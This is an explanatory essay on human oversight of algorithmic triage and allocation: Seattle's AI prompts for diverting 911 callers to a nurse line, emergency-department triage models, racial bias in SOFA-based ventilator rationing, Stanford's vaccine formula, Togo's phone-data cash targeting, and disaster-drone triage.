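Seattle's work with Corti also began with cardiac arrest. The fire department signed a data-sharing agreement with the company in 2019 and rebuilt its call-taking process with Corti's software around that time. Chris Lombard, an assistant fire chief, told Beekman that the department at first used the AI only to check completed calls. Staff can review only a small percentage of medical calls, but the software can check whether dispatchers asked the right questions in many more.

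The nurse line opened in February 2022. The Seattle Fire Department (2022) said dispatchers would be able to transfer about 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year to it. The city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response (AMR), runs the line from Texas. Its nurses can give advice, order an ambulance, arrange a virtual appointment, or book an Uber to take the caller to a clinic.

The department changed AMR's contract the same year. Until then, ambulances answering 911 calls had to arrive within an hour, according to EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews. The new terms set no time limit for ambulances ordered by the nurse line, and the city stopped tracking how long those callers waited. Some other cities with nurse lines track these waits and set time standards for them.

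By the time the prompts began in December 2023, managers had already made the most important ethical choice. Transferred callers who turned out to need an ambulance had lost the city's guarantee that it would come promptly. The software now analyses every medical call and shows the dispatcher a message when it classifies the caller as suitable for the nurse line. The dispatcher then decides whether to move the caller out of the system with the time limit, but would have to know the contract to realise that.

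### What a 32% rise in transfers means

Corti (2024) announced that the fire department was sending over 50% more referrals to nurse lines. It quoted the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, who credited Corti's "cutting edge technology and real-time prompting". In May 2026, a department spokesperson told Beekman that the increase was 32%. A Corti spokesperson said the increase was in line with the department's protocols.

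The lower figure still suggests that the prompts changed what dispatchers did, though it comes from comparing periods while the city's call load was rising. It doesn't show whether the right callers went to the nurse line. The prompts may have led dispatchers to transfer callers with minor problems who would otherwise have got an ambulance, or callers who needed one. The department pays Corti about $260,000 a year, and in May it had no measures to share showing whether the AI improved outcomes for callers.

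To judge the prompts, the department would need to look separately at the callers who went to the nurse line because of them, since the overall rate of serious illness among transferred callers could understate the added risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that dispatchers used to transfer 1,000 callers a month, of whom 5 were seriously ill, and now transfer 1,320, of whom 21 are. The overall rate is 1.6%, but among the 320 callers added by the prompts, 16 are seriously ill, or 5%.

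Lombard said the prompts were meant to help dispatchers identify suitable calls more consistently. But Beekman reports that Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that dispatchers were still using the nurse line at different rates.

The persistent differences in how often Seattle's dispatchers transfer callers to the nurse line are weak evidence that they do not follow every software prompt. If they did, those who had rarely used the nurse line would have gained the most transfers, and the rates should have moved closer together. But the differences could persist even if dispatchers followed every prompt, because they might still vary in how often they transfer callers without one. The department could clarify this by publishing how often each dispatcher accepts a prompt and what happens to the callers afterwards.

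Sayre nevertheless told the symposium that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls. An increase in transfers can show that dispatchers respond to the prompts, but not that the prompts are safe. Wrongly diverting a caller would do more harm in those more serious calls.

### The department's defence

The department's main defence is that dispatchers still make the final decision. Lombard says they face no penalty for ignoring a prompt, and describes the department's approach as conservative. Corti says it supports dispatchers' work and does not replace or override clinical judgement.

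The lack of a penalty matters because expected blame could strongly affect a dispatcher's choices. Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates, a nonprofit, warned that human control could erode if dispatchers had an incentive to agree with the AI. A department can create such an incentive without punishing anyone, because dispatchers know that ambulances are scarce and that their managers want the nurse line used more.

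KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reported that fire chief Harold Scoggins defended the policy to the city council in September 2026 by saying that the department has a limited number of units and a rapidly rising call load. This is a serious ethical argument and a good reason to have a nurse line, but the department would need evidence about outcomes to show that the AI helps choose the right people for it.

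Scoggins also acknowledged that the department does not track callers after transferring them. He said they had a lower-level emergency and were "now out of our system". This reasoning assumes that the dispatcher and the software were right about the caller, which tracking would test. Without tracking, dispatchers also lack the feedback they need to learn which prompts to distrust.

Councilmember Rob Saka welcomed the department's approach and said it was important to keep humans in the loop. But a dispatcher can only review one call at a time, and cannot restore the time limit for nurse-ordered ambulances or find out how many diverted callers got worse.

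### A death before the prompts

In 2022 Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, called 911, and a dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line. She then waited more than ten hours for an ambulance. She called 911 four more times that evening, according to EMS1, and dispatchers told her to keep waiting. One of them, after hearing about her congestive heart failure, said, "We are not going to play that game." The ambulance came in the middle of the night, but Hogan did not answer her phone and the crew left without her. Her body was found in her apartment six weeks later.

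Hogan's estate sued the city and AMR for wrongful death. Both denied the allegations, and AMR settled the case in summer 2026. EMS1 noted in another article that it is unclear whether the wait killed her.

The live AI prompts began in December 2023, the year after Hogan's death, so they cannot have caused her transfer or her wait. However, the OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls*, an AI-generated summary in a public database of AI incidents, says the prompts contributed to delayed responses and at least one wrongful death lawsuit. Corti's chief executive may have added to the confusion by writing that AI has given Seattle's dispatch system real-time support since 2019. Lombard says the department did not use AI during live calls until later, and then only for the nurse line.

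Hogan's case is still relevant to oversight because it shows what could happen to a transferred caller with no AI involved. The dispatcher who heard about her heart failure had information that might have changed his decision. His reply suggests that he thought she was trying to jump the queue, but one sentence is not enough to tell whether he dismissed the risk or never considered it. An alert about ethics might not have helped if he did not believe her. Managers had also removed the one-hour limit, under which a ten-hour wait would have been a clear breach of contract. The contract still had no one-hour limit when the prompts began to increase the number of people subject to it.

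### A warning from 2019

The department introduced the prompts without telling callers or holding a public review. A Seattle ordinance requires the city to review surveillance technologies likely to raise concerns about social justice, but the city did not assess the AI under it. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, told Beekman he did not see how the department could escape such a review. His colleague Ryan Calo pointed out that callers cannot avoid the technology, because they have no alternative in a medical emergency.

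The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that a city technology officer warned the fire department in 2019 that experimenting with AI on medical calls posed equity risks. She knew of research showing that AI could worsen bias by race and gender, and worried about its effect on life-or-death decisions. Her recommendations, which included a plan to share details with the public, apparently led to little action. Her warning became public in November 2026. According to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), she also warned in the memo of bias based on accents and disabilities, and experts have called on the department to suspend the AI until it completes a public evaluation.

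The memo shows that someone had noticed an ethical issue four years before the live prompts began, with no deadline and no caller on the line, though it does not show that the prompts are biased. The department then failed to act on most of her recommendations. Dispatchers cannot easily make up for this. If the software misread callers with a particular accent, each dispatcher would see a few odd prompts among many and would probably attribute them to chance. Finding the pattern would require comparing prompts and outcomes across thousands of calls.

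The city has reviewed a different Corti product much more carefully. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a six-month pilot in which software transcribes paramedics' conversations with patients and extracts details for the medical record. Paramedics have to check the transcript, then check the extracted details before copying them into the record. Where possible, they also tell patients about the software, and patients can refuse it. A mistake could still hurt someone, but a paramedic is beside the patient and can correct it. Callers to 911 have had no such notice or choice about software that influences whether an ambulance comes.

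Officials told the council in September that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI program. Bob Kettle, who chairs the council's public safety committee, wants the city to track waits for nurse-ordered ambulances and consider time standards for them. But AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to any change before the contract ends.

### AI in other call centres

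Carey (2026) reported in *Survey* in December that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 emergency communications professionals surveyed said AI should start with routine tasks such as transcribing calls, handling non-emergency calls and translating. They broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers.

The 42% figure is a poor measure of how many centres use AI to influence who gets an ambulance, because it combines centres that use AI with those only considering it and covers many kinds of software. Seattle's live prompts may still be unusual. Beekman reports that nearby Snohomish and Kitsap counties recently began using AI agents to answer their non-emergency lines, and that Snohomish also has an AI assistant for emergency calls.

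Tasks that respondents consider routine can also involve ethical choices. Before AI can handle non-emergency calls, someone has to decide which calls qualify, and people sometimes play down serious symptoms. Translation determines what information the dispatcher receives. If a caller says her chest feels crushed and the software translates this as "discomfort", the dispatcher may reason correctly from a wrong description. In both cases, the dispatcher might never see a recommendation to question.

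### What emergency department models predict

American emergency departments mostly use the Emergency Severity Index. A nurse assesses each arriving patient in person and assigns a level from 1, for those who need life-saving treatment immediately, to 5. Among patients who can safely wait, the level depends largely on how many resources, such as blood tests and scans, the nurse expects them to need. The index therefore combines danger and expected workload.

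Triage nurses often assign the wrong urgency level. Dana Sax and colleagues examined 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California and reported in 2023 that nurses had rated 3.3% of patients as less urgent than they were and 28.9% as more urgent. Black patients were 18.5% more likely than white patients to receive a rating that was too low.

Developers hope that AI can do better, but they first have to choose what it should predict. Some train models to reproduce the triage levels that nurses assigned, but such a model could also learn the nurses' mistakes, including any tendency to underrate the urgency of Black patients' conditions. Others predict whether the hospital will admit the patient, which depends partly on free beds and on whether anyone can look after the patient at home. Still others predict intensive care or death. Those outcomes reflect danger more directly,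 but they leave out pain, and a patient whom early treatment saved from collapse counts as never having been at risk.

A nurse who sees only "level 3" cannot tell which of these predictions produced it. The developers chose the criteria for urgency, and the nurse can overrule individual results but cannot change those criteria.

### Accuracy, overrides and waiting times

Much of the evidence that triage models are accurate comes from records of past visits. In 2018 Scott Levin and colleagues tested a model on 172,726 visits and found that it would have moved more than a tenth of level 3 patients to a more urgent level. Of those patients, 6.2% later needed intensive care or an emergency procedure, compared with 1.7% of the patients it would have left at level 3.

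The model found a group at higher risk, but about 94 of every 100 patients it would have moved up needed neither intensive care nor an emergency procedure, and each would have gone ahead of somebody else. As with the ambulance threshold, whether this is worthwhile depends on how the two harms compare. A triage nurse might notice this trade-off more easily than a dispatcher, even when the score describes only one patient, because the people who will wait longer may be sitting a few metres away.

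Language models can also rank patients from written notes. In 2024 Christopher Williams and colleagues gave GPT-4 10,000 pairs of patients with different severity levels and asked which patient was more urgent. It agreed with the assigned levels for 89% of pairs. On a sample of 500 pairs it scored 88%, and a doctor scored 86%. More recent models may well do better, but the test measured agreement with levels that staff had assigned in ordinary practice, so a model that correctly disagreed with a nurse would have been marked wrong.

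In 2025, R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues compared care before and after three emergency departments introduced an AI triage tool whose recommendations nurses could reject. They reported that triage became more accurate and patients moved through the departments faster. This comparison is more useful than a test on old records because it includes how nurses responded to the advice. But it was observational, so changes in staffing, the mix of patients or the number of free beds could have affected the results. In a randomised trial, a department could switch the advice on for some shifts and off for others, so that these changes would tend to balance out.

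Overrides are hard to evaluate even with good records. Suppose the AI recommends level 3 for a man with stomach pain, but the nurse is worried and makes him level 2. A doctor sees him at once, finds an infection and treats it, and he goes home two days later without needing intensive care. If triage is judged by whether patients needed intensive care, the AI would count as right and the nurse as wrong, although the nurse's decision may be why he recovered. Wrongly leaving a patient to wait is easier to detect, because the patient may collapse. A hospital that scores its nurses against such outcomes could discourage the overrides that help patients.

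### A biased reading inside the score

A recommendation can also be unfair because it relies on a widely trusted measurement that is less accurate for some patients. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in the blood by shining light through the skin, usually on a finger. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with laboratory tests of arterial blood at the University of Michigan Hospital. Among readings of 92% to 96%, which look fairly safe, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of those from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. They found a similar gap in data from other hospitals. The patients were already in hospital, so the rates could differ among people arriving at an emergency department.

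An oximeter's error can carry over into the National Early Warning Score, which British hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse. The score assigns points to each vital sign, and a total of 5 or more calls for an urgent review. A patient who is breathing 22 times a minute (2 points) with a pulse of 100 (1 point) has 3 points before oxygen is counted, if the other signs are normal. If the patient's oxygen level is 89%, an accurate oximeter adds 3 points, for a total of 6. An oximeter that reads 94% adds only 1, for a total of 4, which is below the threshold for an urgent review.

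An AI model that uses the same reading can make the same mistake, and an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal it. Developers who check the model against intensive care admissions are relying on the decisions of doctors who looked at the same oximeter. If those doctors wrongly sent a Black patient home, the model's low-risk score for that patient would count as correct. Deaths after discharge would expose some of these errors, but only if the hospital learned of the deaths.

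Developers could include race in the model so that an oxygen reading of 94% counted as more dangerous for a Black patient. This might catch some cases of low oxygen that oximeters miss, but race is a poor guide to skin tone, and many doctors object to formulas that treat patients differently by race. More accurate oximeters would be better, though hospitals would have to buy them, and a model trained on readings from the old ones would need retesting.

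In this case the important ethical choices came well before triage. Manufacturers decided whom to test their devices on, hospitals decided which to buy, and developers decided to treat the reading as equally reliable for everyone. A nurse who knows about the problem can be more cautious with a dark-skinned patient who is breathing fast despite a reading of 94%, and ask for an arterial blood test, though the test is painful and takes time while others wait. Without that knowledge, a nurse may check the AI's score against the monitor and find that they agree, because the score was calculated from the same faulty reading.

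## Allocating scarce treatment and disaster relief

If a faulty oximeter reading sends a patient to the back of an emergency department's queue, the patient will usually still get treatment, but later. When a hospital has run out of ventilators, a similar flaw could deprive a patient of the only treatment that might save them. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states wrote or revised crisis standards of care for such a shortage, and most relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score.

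SOFA is a scoring rule rather than an AI system. A European society of intensive care doctors created it in 1994 to describe how badly a patient's organs were failing. Doctors give 0 to 4 points each for breathing, blood pressure, kidneys, liver, blood platelets and consciousness. The total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher total is supposed to mean a lower chance of survival.

### From a score to a place in the queue

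When there are too few intensive care beds or ventilators, American crisis standards abandon first come, first served and give priority to the patients most likely to survive. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) examined three widely copied plans. All three use the SOFA score to sort patients into priority groups, but with different cut-offs. A patient with a score of 7 would be in the first group under New York's or Maryland's plan and in the second under Pennsylvania's.

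Of the 32 state procedures in *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity*, 20 listed other illnesses that would limit or rule out a patient's access to scarce treatment, and 21 considered how long the patient would probably live after discharge.

Massachusetts combined these considerations by adding points, as Riviello, Dechen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*. A patient received 1 to 4 points for the SOFA score and 0, 2 or 4 for long-term prognosis, and patients with the lowest totals came first. Suppose a woman has a SOFA score of 9 but was healthy before, and a man has a score of 5 but will probably die of another illness within five years. She gets 2 points and goes into the highest priority group, while he gets 3 and goes into the middle one. His lower SOFA score suggests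 that he is more likely to survive the next few days, but the plan favours her because she could live longer. Officials settled trade-offs like this one when they decided how many points to add for a short life expectancy.

### Errors that differ by race

SOFA scores kidney function using creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Black patients have higher creatinine on average than white patients whose kidneys work equally well, so they can gain points without being sicker. Chronic kidney disease is also more common among Black patients, and the score treats it much like sudden kidney failure.

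Miller and colleagues tested the score on records of 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. In Pennsylvania's top priority group, 2.7% of Black patients and 3.8% of white patients died. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, the researchers found that the odds of death in that group were 35% lower for Black patients than for white patients, so the score had overstated how sick the Black patients were.

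To estimate how many Black patients the original plan would harm, the researchers raised the cut-off for Black patients by two points, until those who qualified were as likely to die as the white patients who qualified. They counted the Black patients who newly qualified as people the original plan had wrongly passed over.

| Plan | SOFA score for first priority | SOFA score for last priority | Black patients wrongly denied first priority in a severe shortage (estimate) |
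|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | below 6 | 12 or more | 15.6% |
| New York | below 8 | 12 or more | 9.0% |
| Maryland | below 9 | 15 or more | 6.5% |

The 15.6% probably overstates how many patients lost their place because the score misjudged their risk. It represents 2,601 hospital stays by Black patients with scores of 6 or 7, which put them in the second group. The published counts show that about 9% of these stays ended in death, which is lower than the 11% for white patients with the same scores but higher than the 4% for white patients in the top group. A plan that aims to save the most lives would rank patients by their own chances of survival, which is a different standard from equal average death rates. The number of patients the plan wronged depends on which standard is chosen.

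Other studies also found that SOFA overestimates Black patients' risk. In *Equitably Allocating Resources During Crises*, a study of patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals, Ashana and colleagues estimated that SOFA would wrongly exclude 9.4% of Black patients from the highest priority group. Leaving creatinine out of the score reduced the error. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* found that SOFA and two more elaborate scores predicted too many deaths, most noticeably among Black and Hispanic patients.

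*What Should Be Roles of Federal Clinician Governors in Motivating Equity* (Mikell, Savage Hoggard and Schmidt, 2023) cites one study that found SOFA equally accurate across racial and ethnic groups. This need not contradict the other studies, because researchers often measure accuracy by how well a score ranks patients. A score could rank Black patients correctly among themselves and still be two points too high for each of them, which would harm them only when they competed with white patients for the same ventilator.

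### When one group arrives sicker

Even a score that predicts equally well for everyone can produce unequal results. Riviello and colleagues studied 498 intensive care patients at six Boston-area hospitals, which scored them in April and May 2020 in case ventilators ran out. The hospitals never ran out, so no patient lost treatment because of the scores.

The plan would have put 15.2% of Black patients in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of everyone else. That was only 12 Black patients, and with 11, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The score predicted deaths about as well for Black patients as for white patients. The researchers attribute the difference to Black patients arriving sicker. Of the Black patients in the study, 72% had COVID-19, compared with 32% of the white patients.

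A better kidney measure would not remove this kind of inequality. If racism has made people sicker, a plan that favours the healthiest patients will add to the harm even when every prediction is correct. Some ethicists therefore propose reserving a share of ventilators for people from disadvantaged areas, or using disadvantage to break ties, while others propose a lottery.

Riviello and colleagues simulated a lottery among the 244 patients who had needed a ventilator, assuming that anyone who went without one would die. In a severe shortage, with 140 patients going without, the score led to 76 extra deaths and the lottery to 88. With 30 going without, the score led to 8 and the lottery to 23. The lottery did not consistently help any racial group. Mikell and colleagues describe another simulation, in which a lottery removed the racial differences in survival but saved the fewest lives. Giving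 ventilators to the youngest first saved the most, and more Black patients survived than with the lottery. Both simulations suggest that a lottery saves fewer lives than the other methods tested, but their results differ on whether it makes survival more equal.

As with Seattle's prompts, it takes thousands of records to find out whether the score is wrong about one group. Whoever has the authority to write the plan should decide how much to compensate people for arriving sicker.

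### Revisions and their side effects

Massachusetts published its plan on April 7, 2020. Advocates objected that it penalised patients with chronic illnesses, which are more common among minorities and disabled people, and the state issued a revised version on April 20. The Boston hospitals then stopped scoring patients on a list of illnesses and instead asked doctors whether, in their best clinical judgement, the patient would probably live more than one year and more than five years.

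It is unclear whether this helped. Neither version of the long-term score differed significantly by race in the Boston data, but fewer than 300 patients received each version. The change also gave more weight to doctors' impressions. A doctor who assumes a disabled patient will die young can now build that assumption into the score, and a colleague would find that judgment harder to challenge than an entry on a list.

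In 2020 the federal Office for Civil Rights warned hospitals against denying care because of stereotypes about age or disability, and many other states responded by removing age from their plans or giving it less weight. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) argue in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* that these changes made the plans worse at their main purpose, saving lives. They studied 7,660 patients, most of whom had COVID-19, at 22 Midwestern hospitals and tested the scores at ten of those hospitals.

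Given a random patient who died and a random survivor, SOFA would correctly identify the one who died about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. New York's three priority groups did even worse, at 51%, while a score that combined SOFA with age reached 62%. SOFA alone predicted death rates of 13% for patients under 40 and 14% for those over 80. The actual rates were 5% and 31%.

The combined score adds 0.26 points for each year of age over 18. A 60-year-old with a SOFA score of 5 gets 5 + 0.26 × 42 = 15.9 points, and a 30-year-old with a SOFA score of 12 gets 12 + 0.26 × 12 = 15.1. Lower scores get priority, so the 30-year-old would be slightly ahead. New York's plan would instead put the 60-year-old in its first priority group and the 30-year-old in its last.

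Using age to predict survival is different from treating older people's lives as worth less, but a patient turned away at 75 may not care about the difference. Adding age to SOFA also did little to correct its overestimate of deaths among Black patients. At the test hospitals, 12.0% of Black patients' episodes on life support ended in death, while SOFA predicted 13.6% and the combined score predicted 13.4%.

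### What carries over to AI

Hermsen and colleagues know of no one who has used a complex prediction model to ration life support, so the SOFA studies are not evidence about how AI performs in a ventilator shortage. They do show what can go wrong when authorities decide who gets treatment using a score designed to describe illness. An AI model that uses creatinine could make the same error, and someone would still have to choose its cut-offs.

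SOFA is much easier to inspect than most AI. It has six parts, so researchers could remove one and see what changed, and a doctor can recalculate a patient's score in a few minutes. A model with hundreds of inputs might predict survival better, but a doctor could not recalculate its prediction by hand. However, developers could retrain the model when they found an error, whereas thousands of doctors would have to learn a new version of SOFA.

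Missing information affects the allocation of both scarce treatment and disaster relief. By convention, doctors and researchers give an untested organ 0 points, as though it were healthy. This moves the patient up the queue in a ventilator shortage, but in other schemes missing information moves people down.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a formula to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Only seven of its more than 1,300 resident doctors and fellows were on the list. Residents are doctors in training, and many were treating COVID-19 patients. The list included some administrators and senior doctors who were working from home.

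According to MIT Technology Review, the formula gave each person up to 3.48 points. Older people received more points for age, and those over 65 or under 25 received a bonus, so most residents gained little from this part. The largest share of points depended on the person's job, including how common COVID-19 was among staff in the same role and department. A third part drew on California's vaccine guidelines. The job score did not directly measure contact with infected patients, so an outbreak among people working from home could count as much as one on a ward. Residents, who rotate between departments, were also told that they had lost points because they had no fixed location to enter.

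Each input sounds reasonable, and time pressure does not explain the mistake well. A manager told protesting residents that ethicists and infectious disease experts had worked on the formula for weeks. Hospital leaders blamed a "very complex algorithm", but the formula only added up a few numbers and used no machine learning. The reviewers seem to have considered whether the inputs were fair without checking whether the resulting list made sense, although counting the residents on it would have taken a few minutes.

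The residents saw the problem as soon as they learned who was on the list. In a letter on December 17, their representatives said it was their understanding that someone had identified the error two days earlier and that leaders had decided to release the list without revising it. About 100 residents protested the next day, and the hospital apologised and promised them earlier doses. If the letter was right, the reviewers missed an ethical problem, and the leaders released the list after learning of it.

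### Emergency cash in Togo

In April 2020, Togo's government launched an emergency cash programme called Novissi. It first paid informal workers in and around the capital, whom it identified by the occupations listed on the voter roll. To extend the payments to rural areas, the government needed to find people in extreme poverty, but it had no register of household incomes and its last census dated from 2011.

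The government, the charity GiveDirectly and researchers first used satellite images and survey data to choose the 100 poorest cantons (small administrative districts). They then surveyed thousands of phone subscribers about their living standards and trained a machine-learning model to recognise patterns of phone use associated with poverty. People in the chosen cantons could register by phone, and the programme paid those the model estimated were living on less than $1.25 a day.

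In a 2022 evaluation by Emily Aiken and colleagues, the method missed roughly half of the poorest people it was meant to reach, but the alternatives available to the government were worse. Compared with paying everyone in selected areas, the model reduced these exclusion errors by 4–21%. Its exclusion errors were 9–35% higher than those of methods that relied on a complete household register, but Togo would have had to build that register first, with officials visiting homes during a pandemic.

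To illustrate the effect of delay with invented figures, suppose that 1,000 families need help, and that the phone model would reach 500 of them next month while a household survey would reach 650 in a year. The survey does more good only if a payment next year is worth more than 77% (500/650) of a payment now, which is surely not true for a family that cannot buy food this month. The government could also pay the 500 at once and use the survey to look for the rest.

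This argument supports using the model quickly, but it does not justify ignoring the 500 families the model missed. Some people in Togo had no phone, no voter card or no idea that the programme existed, and a better model would not have found them. Others registered, but their phone use made them look too prosperous. The researchers found no evidence that the model wrongly excluded women more often than men. An excluded person might still find it hard to appeal, because a prediction based on calling patterns has no obvious mistake to point to.

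People exercised oversight early, when they chose the poverty line and compared the model with other methods. No official then compared individual applicants' cases. Given the number of applicants and the need for speed, oversight was probably most useful at the earlier stage.

### SAPEA's judgement on moral trade-offs

Disaster commanders face similar choices about where to send food, boats and rescue teams. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a rapid review for the European Commission by experts from European science academies, concluded that AI is good at standardised tasks with plenty of data, such as forecasting floods or finding damaged buildings in satellite images. It also concluded that AI is not yet well suited to situations that involve moral choices or trade-offs.

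Their case for this second judgement is mainly philosophical. They argue that many values at stake in a crisis are too abstract to put into a formula, that AI cannot take part in democratic debate about them, and that it may have no mandate to influence such decisions. They also warn that officials who routinely hand over hard choices to AI could lose the skill to make them. Tina Comes chaired the group, and the review drew on Comes's earlier argument about urgency and complexity. It is therefore not independent support for that argument.

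The most concrete evidence comes from Burkina Faso, where researchers used the same datasets to rank the country's communes by social vulnerability in two ways. One method followed an established index whose designers chose indicators on theoretical grounds, and the other used a statistical technique to find patterns in the data. Many communes that ranked among the most vulnerable by one method ranked among the least vulnerable by the other. No agreed test of vulnerability exists to settle which ranking is right. An official who saw only one ranking could send food to its top ten communes without knowing that the other ranking had a different top ten.

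This is good evidence that a ranking can hide a choice, but not that people would choose better without AI. The review does not compare AI with officials facing the same trade-offs under stress, and officials' record is mixed. During the Eaton fire near Los Angeles in January 2025, west Altadena received evacuation orders hours after the east side, and nearly all the deaths were in the west.

SAPEA also acknowledges that optimisation software can balance several objectives. Someone has to decide how much each objective matters, and officials could do that before a disaster and publish the result. The review's warning is most convincing against leaving that decision to the software. Limiting the warning to AI would also make little sense, because SOFA and Stanford's formula each involved a moral trade-off, yet SAPEA's definition of AI would exclude both. It counts fixed rules as AI only if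 they include some form of learning or reasoning.

### People the drones cannot see

A system can rank only the people it has data on. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) examines this problem for drone swarms, groups of small aircraft that coordinate with one another under human supervision. The report comes from STEADFAST, a Dutch research project developing swarms for military and rescue work. In a disaster, a swarm could search a wide area, find casualties and suggest whom to help first.

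Longo worries that being visible to the system could gradually become a requirement for rescue. Drones may easily find a man lying in the road and miss a woman under a collapsed roof. If commanders send crews only where the map shows a casualty, nobody will be sent to the woman, even though no one decided that she matters less. Public accounts of the disaster may also leave her out if officials report only how quickly crews reached the people on the map.

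Suppose an earthquake injures 100 people outdoors and 100 indoors. Crews searching on foot find 40 outdoors and 30 indoors. When crews follow drone detections instead, they find 80 outdoors but only 20 indoors. The total rises from 70 to 100, so the drones save time and probably lives, but people indoors are worse off. A commander could reduce this harm by keeping some crews searching buildings, but would have to notice that a part of the map with no detections may not have been searched.

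The drone may also misread the condition of casualties it detects. In one study that Longo describes, drones estimated heart rates with an overall error of 14.3 beats a minute and failed to produce a reading in a third of recordings. Movement, blood, dirt and skin tone all affected the results. An operator who sees only a category and a confidence score may not know that the system had difficulty assessing this particular person. If the category is wrong, the operator who approved it could become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's error.

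Designers of triage systems also make ethical choices. One aerial system checks for severe bleeding and whether casualties can walk, are conscious and show signs of life. Its designers thought it wrong to declare someone dead from the air, so they created a separate violet category. The system gives instructions by loudspeaker, so a casualty who is deaf or doesn't speak the language might not respond and could be put in the wrong category.

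Longo's review is narrative and selective, and it presents the shift from "visible" to "eligible" as possible, not observed. Most of the systems it covers are prototypes tested on healthy volunteers, simulated injuries or small samples. In one set of experiments it cites, people stayed more engaged and complied better with ethical requirements when AI advised them or took on delegated tasks than when it did the triage alone. Nobody has yet shown how commanders would treat the blank parts of the map in a real disaster.

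### Use and proposals

Emergency services already use AI in disasters, mostly to detect or forecast hazards. California's fire agency uses software that scans images from more than a thousand cameras for smoke, and staff check the image before sending crews. Google's Flood Hub publishes AI forecasts of river flooding for more than 100 countries. SAPEA likewise classes satellite image analysis and weather forecasting as established uses of AI, and AI agents that support decisions as experimental.

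These established tools can still affect who gets help. Forecasts may be less reliable for rivers with no gauges and few past records, and camera networks protect only the hillsides they cover. But these tools don't rank people. Evacuation planning is closer to triage, because software that chooses routes to minimise average travel time could leave people without cars until last. SAPEA includes evacuation planning algorithms among the tools that services are piloting or using, and reports that human oversight of crisis tools and testing under stress are inconsistent. It found no evidence yet on how much human control different crisis tasks require.

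### Ethics with urgency

People who want to deploy such tools quickly can argue that an emergency justifies a lighter review, because people may die while a committee deliberates. In 2020 Asaf Tzachor and colleagues instead called for "ethics with urgency". They accepted that AI could save lives in the pandemic and was needed quickly, but argued that haste makes ethical problems more likely, so ethical work has to start earlier and move faster. They wanted developers to anticipate problems before a crisis, find better ways to show that a system is safe, and accept independent oversight.

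Suppose a new tool would save two lives a day, but a serious flaw in it would kill 100 people before anyone noticed. A two-day check would lead to four deaths through delay, so it is worth doing if there is more than a 4% chance that it will find such a flaw in time to fix it. A 30-day review would lead to 60 deaths, so the chance would have to be more than 60%. The case for lighter review is therefore strong when the alternative takes a month, but weak when it takes two days. A review done before the emergency would cause no deaths through delay.

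Researchers could have done much of the work on SOFA before the pandemic. Miller and colleagues used hospital records from 2014 and 2015 that were already available to researchers by then, but did not publish their results until June 2021. At Stanford, a quick look at the finished list would have revealed the problem.

Massachusetts officials answered their critics quickly, in 13 days, by changing the part of the score that the critics had singled out, but they had no data on how the new version would affect different groups. Riviello and colleagues published the first Boston figures almost two years later, and those were still too few to tell whether the change had worked.

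## Designing decision support that keeps ethical choices visible

A review before an emergency can correct a score or a threshold, but the doctor or dispatcher who later receives the recommendation still has only the screen to judge it by. Designers can change what the screen shows or make people think before they accept the advice. Both changes are meant mainly for people who have not noticed the ethical choice, and anything extra to read or do takes time while the patient waits.

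### Information or a recommendation

A display can summarise what is known about a patient and leave the decision to the doctor. People who get no recommendation may be more likely to reason for themselves. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested this with 35 doctors and other clinicians from six American health systems, all trained to treat severe injuries.

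Each clinician listened to reports on 12 simulated patients, based on real cases at a children's hospital, and decided whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each report lasted about a minute and a half, and a countdown clock gave them until 30 seconds after it ended to decide. In three cases they had no AI. In another three, a display collected the findings during the report and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the other six, the same display added recommendations when the report ended. The AI was simulated, and a quarter of its recommendations were wrong.

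Clinicians' odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and recommendations as with no AI. With information alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two displays was not significant either, so it is unclear whether the recommendations added anything. Neither display slowed the clinicians down.

The recommendations also rarely changed clinicians' answers. About a third of the time, clinicians had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared. When a correct recommendation contradicted a clinician's answer, the clinician switched in 15 of 66 cases, a relative AI reliance of 0.23. When a wrong recommendation contradicted a correct answer, the clinician kept that answer in 29 of 31 cases, a relative self-reliance of 0.94. These clinicians made more errors by ignoring good advice than by following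 bad advice, perhaps because most had decided before they saw the recommendation.

Participants disagreed about whether they wanted AI recommendations at all. Eighteen said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 said they had ignored them. One emergency doctor found it useful to have to stop and think, even when the AI was wrong. A surgical resident worried about being afraid to go against it. A senior surgeon objected that "many of these decisions are based on values and not data", and asked whose recommendations the AI had learned from.

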